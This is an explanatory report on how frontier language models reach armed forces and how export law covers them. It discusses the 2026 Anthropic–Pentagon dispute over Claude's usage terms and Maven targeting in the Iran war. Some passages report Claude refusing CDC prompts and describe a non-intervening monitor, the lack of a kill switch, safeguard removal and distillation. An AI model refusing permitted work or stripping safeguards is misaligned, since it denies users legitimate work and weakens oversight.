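# Military Use of Frontier AI Models and the Case for Restricting Their Export

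## How language models reach armed forces and what export law covers

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Most are large language models, programs trained on large amounts of text, and often images and computer code, to respond to what a user types. Companies build them mainly for civilian customers, but since 2023 armed forces have also used them to sort intelligence, propose targets and plan operations. In 2026 the United States used them in a raid on Venezuela and in a war against Iran. Companies sell the same models across borders, and some developers let anyone download theirs, so governments have begun to ask whether they should control AI models as they control arms and other sensitive technology. Whether they can depends on what crosses the border when a foreign army obtains a model, and on what existing law allows a government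 to forbid.

### What a model is and what armies do with it

Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, divides the making of a model into four steps: deciding what the model is for, gathering and preparing data, choosing a learning method, and training. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that Brockmann describes as essentially the model's knowledge. A frontier model has many billions of them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the entire working model consists of the weights and the architecture, which is the program's plan for combining them. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model, retrain it or remove its safeguards without further help from the developer. Someone who uses the model through a website sends prompts and receives answers, but does not receive the weights.

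Armies used machine learning well before language models, mostly in narrow systems for recognising images. Engineers collected thousands of aerial pictures, people marked the trucks in them, and the trained program then drew boxes around trucks in new footage. If the army wanted it to find boats, somebody had to collect and mark pictures of boats. A general-purpose language model follows written instructions, so the same weights that draft letters for a hospital can summarise an interrogation without new training. Its errors can also be harder to catch. An analyst can check a box against the picture underneath it, but must go back to the original reports to notice that a fluent summary contains a claim found in none of them.

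Whether a model was built for a weapon or for general use matters legally because export law classifies items largely by their purpose. Many arms producers collect and label their own training data, and Brockmann points out that this makes it easier to tell when a model is part of a weapon. Off-the-shelf, general-purpose models lack this sign of military purpose.

Armies use language models mostly for staff work. The models summarize intelligence reports, translate intercepted calls, draft alternative plans for officers to debate, and write code, which may include code for breaking into networks. The task closest to the use of force is ranking targets. According to *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* (2026), a note on arms regulation by the law firm Friling Law, an AI targeting engine may merge data from several sensors, rank possible targets, recommend ways to engage them, and adjust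 the parameters of a strike in real time. A language model can perform some of these steps within a larger program, such as Palantir's Maven Smart System, the US military's platform for combining sensor and intelligence data.

Software of this sort is a decision-support system, which gathers information and recommends actions while a person decides. An autonomous weapon, as the US Defense Department defines it, selects and engages targets without further human intervention once activated. The difference is where the output goes, since the same ranked list could appear on an officer's screen or pass straight to a launcher. An officer who approves each target after a few seconds' glance is still using decision support, because the definition sets no minimum for the officer's attention. Brockmann finds no convention or clear norm, for autonomous weapons or for decision support, that a licensing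 office could use to decide which exports to refuse.

### Four routes across a border

The most direct route is a transfer of weights, in which the developer sends the file to a foreign customer, who runs it on the customer's own machines. This suits armed forces because they keep their most secret networks off the internet. A government can require a licence before the transfer and attach conditions to it. Afterwards it has little control, because the customer can copy the file again and keep using it without updates or permission. Even the first transfer is hard to detect, since the weights of a large model fit on a few hard drives or can be sent as ordinary encrypted traffic without passing through customs. Brockmann writes that authorities have to rely on audits and digital forensics to prove a violation, and that some exporters do not realise that they are exporters. A licence rule also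 does nothing to deter theft of the weights.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them without giving a name, including a hostile army. A government can restrict access to the model only before release, because a later order to withdraw it would remove the official page but not the copies already held in many countries. After release, the government can still withhold the rest of what an army needs, chiefly advanced chips and expert help in adapting the model.

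Remote access, the use of a model over the internet while its weights stay on the provider's servers, leaves far more control with the provider and with any government that can give it orders. The provider can refuse a country, keep records of what a customer asks, and close an account the same day, after which the customer has only the answers already received. But a user can hide behind a reseller or a front company in a third country. A rival can also send the model a very large number of questions and train another model on the replies, a practice known as distillation. How much of the model's ability the rival can copy depends on how many answers it collects before someone notices.

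The last route is the sale of a larger system that includes a model, such as a targeting platform, a drone's control station or a translation unit. This is a familiar kind of arms sale, with a named buyer and a contract, so the exporting government can refuse it, limit how the system is used, and later withhold updates and support. How much control remains after the sale depends on how the manufacturer built the system. The supplier can switch off a model that runs on servers in its own country, but the buyer keeps the weights if they are installed in the equipment. Blocking one company's model also achieves little if the buyer can replace it with an open-weight model (one whose weights are free to download) that does the same job.

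### Export control from the start

An export control law forbids sending certain things abroad without a government licence. The licensing office works mainly from lists. The British government's guide, *The UK Military List of Items That Require Export Authorisation* (2013), makes the usual distinction between items specifically for military use and dual-use items, which have civil and military purposes, and also includes associated software and technology. A dual-use entry normally gives technical thresholds that a manufacturer of lasers or sensors can check a product against.

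Control lists are incomplete, so governments add end-use controls, also known as catch-all controls. These can require a licence for an unlisted item, even an ordinary laptop, because of who will use it or what it will be used for. Under the international standard that Brockmann describes, they apply to goods destined for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and their delivery systems, or for a military end use in a country under a United Nations arms embargo.

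Many national lists derive from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that agree on common lists for conventional arms and dual-use goods. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), its aim is to prevent destabilising accumulations of arms by making transfers more transparent and responsible. The arrangement is not a treaty. Each member writes the lists into its own law and makes its own licensing decisions. In the European Union, the European Commission's *List of Dual-Use Items* (2025) combines the Wassenaar entries with those of the nuclear, missile, chemical and biological regimes, and binds every EU member state directly. Wassenaar's members change the lists by consensus. They include Russia but not China, which makes the arrangement an awkward forum for deciding quickly what to do about AI.

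A language model could fall under these lists as they stand only as software or as technology, which the military list covers in separate entries, ML21 and ML22. Software is controlled if an entry describes it, or if it was "specially designed or modified" for the development, production or use of a listed item. Technology means specific information necessary for those same activities, and it is controlled only if it is "required" for the item to reach the performance that put it on the list. For example, if a thermal camera needs a licence because its resolution exceeds a threshold, the design file that gets it past the threshold is required technology, but a textbook on optics is not, even if the designers use it often.

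Brockmann thinks a trained model could conceivably count as technology, because the definition lists "models" as an example of technical data, alongside blueprints and formulae. But the law firm Mayer Brown notes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the nearly identical American definition already included the word in 1996, well before today's kind of AI models existed. The word's presence is therefore not evidence that the definition covers trained models, although weights may well be the kind of information it covers.

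The word "required" is the larger obstacle. A general-purpose model may help an engineer with a missile's guidance software, but the missile could reach its listed range without that help. Brockmann reaches the same conclusion about basic learning algorithms, which in most cases have too many applications to count as "required", even if the finished model would be controlled. General-purpose models escape control for much the same reason, though a version trained for one weapon may not. There are also broad exemptions for basic scientific research, information in the public domain and software on general retail sale. Brockmann argues that rules covering every widely applicable model would seriously disrupt AI development and trade. He would prefer states to specify which end uses worry them, and perhaps to add control-list entries for particular sensitive technologies such as facial recognition.

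### The American rules

American export rules matter most here because most of the cases involve American companies. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern items with both civilian and military uses. The State Department administers separate rules for arms.

The EAR does not cover published software or technology, which eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* defines as available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination." Posting it on a public website is one way to qualify. Some encryption software stays under control even after publication, as do files that can drive a machine to make a firearm's frame or receiver. The section makes no such exception for AI models, though the existing ones could serve as models for one. Weights are less certain to count as published if the developer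 posts them but forbids users to pass them on.

If an item falls under the EAR, the exporter checks the Commerce Control List. Each entry has a code, in which the first digit gives the category (4 is computers) and the letter gives the type of item (D is software, E is technology). Items with no entry are labelled EAR99, and exporters can send them to most buyers in most countries without a licence. BIS also has a holding category, 0Y521, and Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use it to publish technical thresholds for AI models.

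Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, an export includes any transmission out of the United States and any release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, which is called a deemed export. CustomsMobile's *§ 734.15* reproduces the next rule, under which a release includes any inspection that reveals technology or source code and any spoken or written exchange of it. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the form of a program that a machine executes. Citizens, permanent residents and people with protected status are exempt, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports*. According to the Harvard essay, access to weights is probably a release of technology, so an AI laboratory may be making an export when it gives a foreign engineer in San Francisco access to its weights. Whether that needs a licence depends on the engineer's country and on whether the weights are controlled.

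BIS's *§ 744.21 Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'* is the American end-use rule for armed forces. Military end users include armies, navies, air forces, national police, most government intelligence bodies, and anyone whose work supports military end uses. If the exporter knows the destination is military, the rule requires a licence for every item subject to the EAR going to Russia or Belarus, but only for items on a supplementary list going to China, Burma, Cambodia, Nicaragua or Venezuela. Officials review applications for those five countries with a presumption of denial. For Russia and Belarus, they refuse nearly everything except food and medicine.

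The same section closes the gap by allowing BIS to inform an individual company that it needs a licence to export an item, listed or not, because of an unacceptable risk of military use in one of these countries. Lawyers call this notice an is-informed letter. BIS can send it without publishing a rule, and the Harvard essay stresses that it is confidential. BIS may also give notice orally at first, as long as it follows up in writing within two working days. Section 744.22, on military intelligence, contains a parallel power. These powers appeal to a government facing a new technology because they are fast, but the company has no public comment period in which to object, and its competitors may not learn where the limits lie.

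Two other end-use rules are relevant to AI. BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) restricted Americans' support for certain foreign military-intelligence services, even when the items involved are not subject to the EAR. BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) warns that exporters may need a licence to provide access to advanced chips for training AI models that could serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in China and other countries under a US arms embargo.

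The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) govern arms proper, which appear on the US Munitions List. They cover the listed "defense articles", technical data directly related to them, and "defense services", meaning help to foreigners with such articles. Friling Law argues that software specially designed or modified for a listed weapon, or built into one, may count as technical data, and so may weights and training data if they reflect how the weapon performs. An engineer who helps a foreign team tune a targeting system on a video call may provide a defense service without sending a file. The firm's examples are hypothetical and its claims tentative, but they follow the structure of the rules. A company that is unsure which rules apply can ask the State Department for a ruling through a commodity jurisdiction request.

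ITAR is also stricter than the EAR about releases to foreign engineers and about publication. Under the EAR, a release counts as an export to the engineer's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains that under ITAR it counts as an export to every country where the engineer holds or has ever held citizenship, or holds permanent residency. A release to a Canadian who gave up Russian citizenship years ago is therefore an export only to Canada under the EAR, but to both Canada and Russia under ITAR. ITAR's public-domain exemption is narrow, and Friling Law warns that an improper disclosure may itself be a violation.

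### One model under the rules

Suppose a company in California trains Heron, a general-purpose model not built for weapons. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS removed the entry for AI model weights from the control list on 19 November 2026. Assume, then, that Heron matches no entry and is EAR99. If an Indian engineer on a work visa joins the team and gets access to the weights, that is probably a deemed export to India, but it needs no licence.

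The company then sends the weights to a German carmaker. This is an export, but again the company needs no licence. If the Russian army asks for a copy, the company does need one, because the military end-use rule applies to every item, and BIS will refuse it. If the Chinese army asks, the same rule does not by itself require a licence, because Heron is not on the supplementary list. Other provisions may still require one, for instance if the buyer is a military-intelligence service or is on one of the government's lists of restricted parties. Otherwise, the company needs a licence only if BIS sends it a letter requiring one before the sale.

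Next the company offers Heron through a website, and a ministry in the Gulf opens an account. Whether this is an export is disputed. But BIS has long held that foreign use of software on an American server is not an export if the user cannot download the software, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

Later the company publishes the weights of an older version, Heron 1, with no limit on further copying. The EAR no longer covers those weights, and the Chinese army can download them that evening. But if one of the American engineers who made Heron 1 travels to help a Chinese military-intelligence service adapt it, the restriction on Americans' activities still applies.

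Finally, a defence contractor retrains Heron on classified drone footage, installs it on the targeting computer of an armed drone, and offers the drone to an allied air force. The retrained weights are specific to one weapon and contain information about how it works, so they probably count as technical data under ITAR. The contractor needs the State Department's approval to sell the drone and to advise the buyer on how to operate it. The Indian engineer, who handled the original weights without a licence, needs authorisation to open the new ones. ITAR does not cover the general-purpose Heron that the carmaker runs in Germany, although the two sets of weights may differ by only a few weeks of training.

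If the company had started in Paris, the European list would apply instead of the American one. The result for the general-purpose version would be much the same, because no entry names it and only its end use could trigger a licence requirement. A French exporter would also have to determine whether the retrained model is "specially designed" software, and Brockmann notes that national authorities do not all interpret that term the same way.

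## The January 2026 raid in Venezuela and the dispute over terms of use

On 3 January 2026 American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, and flew him to New York. Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* later reported that the military had used Claude, a language model made by the San Francisco company Anthropic, during the raid and not only to prepare for it. The report relied on two unnamed people with knowledge of the matter.

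The difference matters because officers may act on the output within minutes during a raid, when they have little time to check it and a wrong or missing answer does more harm. But Axios could not establish what Claude did on 3 January. The military had earlier used Claude to analyse satellite images and intelligence, which Claude could do at either stage, and nobody Axios quoted linked it to choosing a target or firing a weapon. No Americans died, but Cuba and Venezuela each said they had lost dozens of soldiers and security personnel. Anthropic would not comment on whether anyone had used Claude in any particular operation.

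Claude probably reached the operation through Palantir, which builds the model into its security products under a partnership with Anthropic. Axios called the link unclear, but there is good circumstantial evidence for it. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners since March 2025. Gioino (2026) reports in the Fortune article *Trump team livid about Dario Amodei’s principled stand* that in February Claude was the only large language model authorised on the Pentagon's classified networks. The dispute that followed the operation also began with a question to Palantir.

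### The question to Palantir

A senior administration official told Axios that Anthropic had asked whether the military used its software in the raid, and that the question suggested the company might disapprove. Gioino relays a fuller account from The Hill, a Washington newspaper. In that account, a top Anthropic official asked a senior Palantir executive how the military had used Claude, and the executive took this as disapproval and told the Pentagon about it. Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with the Pentagon, or with partners "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters." The denial does not fully rule out the reported exchange, since a question about how well Claude had worked could count as technical.

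In the lawsuits that followed, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, declared in March that an Anthropic executive, whom he did not name, had commented to a vendor of operational software. Rita Lin, the judge in the California case, could not tell from the government's record whether the executive doubted Claude's ability to do the job, the legality or morality of the use, or something else. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic did to stop the use. Neither side disputed that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had told the Pentagon, before it took action, that the company did not object.

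The D.C. Circuit appeals court described the episode in stronger terms in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). (The Defense Department now calls itself the Department of War.) The judges wrote that a dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would perform. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an unsigned blog post summarising the opinion, the judges linked the episode to Maduro's capture through press reports that Anthropic had put in the record.

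The evidence, as Lin describes it, justifies asking a question but hardly supports a dispute about the contract. Michael himself wrote in a 2 March memorandum that the existing terms "clearly permitted" the use Anthropic had questioned, and a person familiar with the talks told Axios that Anthropic was confident the military had always complied with its policy. Gioino reports that the terms also prohibited "lethal" or "kinetic" applications, so using the model directly in the shooting would probably have breached them, but neither party has accused the military of a breach.

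### From contract to blacklist

Until then the Pentagon had treated Anthropic as a trusted supplier. It gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon's contractors accepted a usage policy, which lists what customers promise not to do with the model. The military version of the policy allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which the model itself would identify a target and launch the strike.

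The disagreement over these terms began before the raid. In autumn 2025 the two sides started discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include similar wording. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions.

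Anthropic had a different objection to each use. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. That objection could stop applying as models improve. Anthropic also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Better models would not resolve the legal concern and might make it more pressing.

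After the reports about the raid, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, told Fortune that the department was reviewing its relationship with Anthropic. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products might let someone sabotage government systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the designation implies that the company is a danger to national security, while using the act implies that it is essential to it.

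Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

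The relationship formally ended a little later. Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice the next day. According to Clearinghouse's history of the case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the contracts were cancelled after that notice. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its branches 180 days to remove the company's products, and the military kept using Claude in the meantime, including in the war against Iran. Talks were also still under way on the morning of 4 March, when Michael, whose memorandum had just called Anthropic an unacceptable threat, emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, "I think we are very close here."

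### What a supplier can see and forbid

Anthropic protects the commercial version of Claude by training it to refuse certain requests, running safeguards that can detect and sometimes interrupt harmful activity, and binding customers to its usage policy. According to the California district court, a monitor in Claude Gov still gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot intervene. Once Anthropic provides the model to the Pentagon or a prime contractor, it has no further part in deployment and cannot see the prompts, change the model or switch it off. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company told the appeals court the same in April and said it had no "kill switch". To update a model, Anthropic has to train a replacement rather than patch the existing one, and the Pentagon and the cloud companies test the replacement before anyone uses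 it.

The arrangement therefore resembles a transfer of weights more than the remote access most civilian customers have to Claude. Lin found that on a classified network, Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing its usage policy and cannot directly see what the Pentagon does. The company would learn of a breach only if someone with access told it. That may be why a question to Palantir was worth asking and why the Pentagon took it so seriously.

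Training is the control that a supplier keeps, because its effects are part of the model. The D.C. Circuit noted that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Lin describes only one such incident. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nothing in the record suggested malice.

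New versions of a model pose a harder problem than the current one. A fixed model cannot start working against its user halfway through an operation, but no army will keep the same model for long. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas told Anthropic's lawyer that it hardly mattered whether the court considered the present model or the one the Pentagon would need three months later, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic chooses the new training that goes into each replacement. Testing before deployment gives the Pentagon a real check on this, and Michael's memorandum did not explain why such testing would be inadequate. Still, testers can miss a refusal that occurs only in an unusual situation.

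### The argument over a veto

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military." The argument behind the charge is serious. Congress and the courts decide what the military may lawfully do, and an elected president commands it. A supplier's terms add limits that no voter chose, and the supplier may interpret them more strictly than the military does. According to Gioino, Pentagon officials also complained that the limits had so many grey areas that they would make the technology useless. An officer in the middle of an operation cannot wait for lawyers to settle whether a drone that picks its own target from an approved list counts as autonomous.

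The best evidence for a literal veto comes from Michael. He declared that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two prohibitions. If he remembers the meeting correctly, a private company would have been ruling on urgent military requests. But the arrangement applied only to uses the contract already prohibited, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in operational decisions. Amodei said in his public refusal that the company had never objected to a particular operation.

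A limit on use that both parties know before they sign is also different from a veto, because the buyer is free to go elsewhere. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its vendors, but she objected to the penalties, which went far beyond losing a contract.

In February, however, Claude was the only language model on the Pentagon's classified networks, so Anthropic's refusal could leave the military without any language model for its most secret work. The complaint about a veto was strongest then. The Pentagon was already negotiating with OpenAI, Google and xAI over classified access, and on 1 May 2026 it widened its list of cleared vendors. With several suppliers, it loses only one model when one company refuses.

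The same change weakens usage policies as a limit on military use. According to Gioino, only xAI had accepted use for all lawful purposes by late February, while the others kept some restrictions. But a company that keeps its restrictions now risks losing the business to one that does not, and the military can then use the second company's model for what the first prohibited. Usage policies therefore restrain the military only as long as every capable supplier insists on them. A statute against autonomous killing or mass surveillance would bind the Pentagon whichever model it bought.

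### Two statutes and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws. Section 3252 of the US code on the armed forces covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader, covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. Both laws govern government purchasing. In June, the government issued a separate export order against two Anthropic models.

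On 26 March, Lin issued a preliminary injunction suspending the section 3252 designation and the two announcements of 27 February. The administration then allowed government employees and contractors to continue using Claude, according to PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She held that the government had punished the company for protected speech and denied it a hearing beforehand, and that Anthropic did not fit the legal definition of a supply-chain risk. The government's whole rationale came from Michael's four-page memorandum, and it had since conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its conduct also did not suggest that it feared sabotage. In April, officials were discussing with Anthropic how to use its new model, Mythos, and the press reported that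 the National Security Agency was already deploying it.

By contrast, the D.C. Circuit, the only court that hears challenges under the 2018 law, ruled against Anthropic. On 8 April it declined to suspend that designation because the judges thought the harm from judicial interference with military supply during a war outweighed one company's financial losses. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, with no bad motive needed. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, quotes the majority's test as "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it." Under that test, training Claude to refuse a task counts as manipulation.

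Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that neighbouring words in the statute, such as "sabotage", limit it to subversive acts carried out by deception. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, any contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon thinks unreasonable becomes a certain risk, even if it states its terms openly. Any company that replaced Anthropic would then face the same choice between agreeing and being labelled a threat.

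The courts also disagreed about motive. Katsas, quoted in Eugene Volokh's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (Reason, 2026), pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years while the Pentagon gave it contracts, and that the Pentagon acted only when the talks failed. Lin observed that the two prohibitions had also been in place for years without alarming anyone, and that Hegseth raised the designation only after the dispute reached the press. The dates cannot settle this, because Amodei refused the term and criticised the Pentagon in the same public statement. Michael gave both reasons in his memorandum, writing that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on its terms and rose again when it became "increasingly hostile" in the press.

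Both rulings can stand because they apply different definitions. Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, that the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. The Pentagon cannot enforce Hegseth's order that contractors cut all commercial ties with the company.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, if necessary before all its judges. The company argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case.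 He relies on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive, which is limited evidence for a prediction.

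## The war against Iran and the claims made for AI targeting

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, hours after President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The American campaign, Operation Epic Fury, began with 38 days of air strikes, which the military planned using the Maven Smart System, which still contained Claude. Pentagon officials have since presented the war as a demonstration of what AI can do for an army. The claim matters for export policy because if a model greatly strengthens an army, a government has reason to keep it from rivals. Testing the claim requires separating the language model's contribution from that of the rest of the platform, and the number of targets struck from what the strikes achieved.

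### From sensor data to a proposed target

Armies had a procedure for choosing targets long before they had Maven. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes it with the help of Shashank Joshi, defence editor of The Economist. A commander asks for options. Intelligence staff use satellite images, intercepted signals and other sources to compile a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no strike" lists of buildings such as schools. A specialist called a weaponeer matches targets with available munitions, and a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of various strikes. Planners turn the database into a war plan, from which the operations staff write orders for particular units.

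Maven speeds up several of these steps by putting them in one program, starting with the collection of data. In 2024 the platform drew on 179 data sources at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer by the Washington think tank CSIS, takes that figure from *Project Maven*, a recent book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. Analysts used to collect such material from separate systems, sometimes as printouts. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the project, said in March that people had once spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it.

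In the next step, detection, image-recognition models search satellite and drone pictures and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target, such as a missile launcher parked beside a warehouse. An analyst then confirms or rejects the label. Maven also searches military databases and public sources for possible targets, so a site can become a candidate because a picture taken that morning shows something there, or because a database has listed it for years.

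Once a user selects the launcher, Maven shows which forces could hit it and ranks them by constraints such as distance, fuel and time to strike. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user picks one of these forces, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said staff previously needed eight or nine systems to do this and moved detections between them by hand.

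An analyst confirms what the software detected, a user chooses the target and the weapon, and a commander approves the strike after hearing from a lawyer. Pentagon policy still requires humans to select every target. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality." But CSIS gives no measurements of either, and it relied partly on Palantir's own unpublished documentation.

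### What the language model adds

Palantir connects language models to Maven through software called the Artificial Intelligence Platform. An officer can use it to ask a question in ordinary English, such as what has changed around an airfield since last week, instead of searching the map and the reports separately. According to CSIS, one tool analyses documents that users upload, and another lets people who cannot program build small functions that run on a language model. Sean Batir, formerly Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that language models can also find patterns over time in thousands of detections from the image-recognition models. They can then help an analyst interpret the enemy's intentions and develop possible responses.

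Published accounts differ on how directly Claude was involved in choosing targets in Iran. The Decoder, summarising a Washington Post report, writes that Claude helped generate around 1,000 prioritised targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets, but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. A source familiar with the military's use of Claude told CBS News that its main task was to sift through and summarise large numbers of intelligence reports. All three may be describing the same work, because a summary that makes one site sound more important than another can move that site up the target list, even if an analyst or another program added it.

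Defense One calls Claude an add-on, a sophisticated interface that helps the other parts of Maven work together. This description is well founded, because Maven could combine data and assess bomb damage before large language models existed, and Palantir's platform offered other models before Claude reached classified networks. A foreign army that obtained Claude's weights would have a model that reads reports well, but it would still lack the sensors, the databases and the software, developed over years, that connects them.

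The only figure for the language model's contribution comes from Manson's book, in which an anonymous official of the geospatial agency credits language models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from image recognition. The agency produced Maven's image-recognition models, so the official was partly praising the agency's own work. CSIS does not report how either increase was measured.

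### Four figures for speed

The best-known figure, about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, comes from the Washington Post report, which The News International's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026) relayed to readers in Pakistan. The newspaper has no stake in Maven, but the number must have come from people inside the campaign, who had an interest in showing how fast it moved. Accounts also differ on what the figure counts. In the Post's account, the military struck 1,000 targets with Maven's help. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that CENTCOM used Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize" roughly that many. These counts can differ because planners can reject targets that the software proposes and strike others that it never proposed.

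Comparisons with earlier wars are also loose. Kane and Chaudhry put the tempo at more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, while CSIS calls it ten times what was possible before Maven. If American forces struck at close to half the Iran rate in 2003, without Maven, the tenfold increase cannot refer to the number of targets they could hit. It may refer to staff work instead. CSIS quotes an assessment that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a celebrated targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 war. That is a large saving in labour, although the assessment compares exercises with a war.

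In a sworn statement filed in June, Stanley said that Maven had enabled American forces to send "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours." The statement was part of a pollution lawsuit in which the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, accuses Elon Musk's company xAI of running dozens of gas turbines at a data centre without permits. The Justice Department sided with xAI and used Stanley's testimony to support its argument that cutting off the data centre's power would harm military operations. That he was under oath is some reason to trust the count, but he was testifying for a party that wanted the court to think xAI's model, Grok, indispensable.

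Stanley's statement was reported as proof that Grok took part in the strikes. But the key sentence, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* (an AFP report), is about Maven. Stanley says separately that Grok is used within Project Maven and has greatly increased efficiency. E&E News' *Trump DOJ supports Musk-owned data center in suit by NAACP* reports that the Justice Department combined the two points, telling the court that the military had used Grok to help send the 2,000 munitions. The Decoder's *DOJ invokes national security to defend xAI's unpermitted gas turbines* notes that Stanley described Grok as one of four models supporting critical operations on classified networks. The quoted parts of his statement don't attribute any strike to any of these models.

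Claude is more likely than Grok to have been used in the first days of the war, because no other model was cleared for the Pentagon's classified networks in late February. CSIS, writing after the bombing had begun, says that Anthropic had powered Maven's language features up to then. But Maven could have taken any one of the 2,000 targets from a database entry to an order without either model.

Stanley's other figure, 13,000 targets in 38 days, is the largest total. He gave it at a technology conference in May, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. By then the Pentagon had ordered Maven moved to his office and had asked Congress for $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system in the 2027 budget. In the same speech, he said the department needed more computing power. Breaking Defense also calls the 13,000 "airstrikes", but aircraft may strike one target several times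 or return to it later.

The Pentagon released usage figures along with the total. Use of Maven on classified networks rose 89 percent from one month to the next. Peak daily consumption of tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes, rose about 45-fold to roughly 20 billion. Breaking Defense estimates that a heavy civilian user may use a quarter of a million a day, so the peak was equivalent to 80,000 such users. Staff clearly used language models a great deal during the war, but it is less clear what they used them for, because the Pentagon declined to give specific examples.

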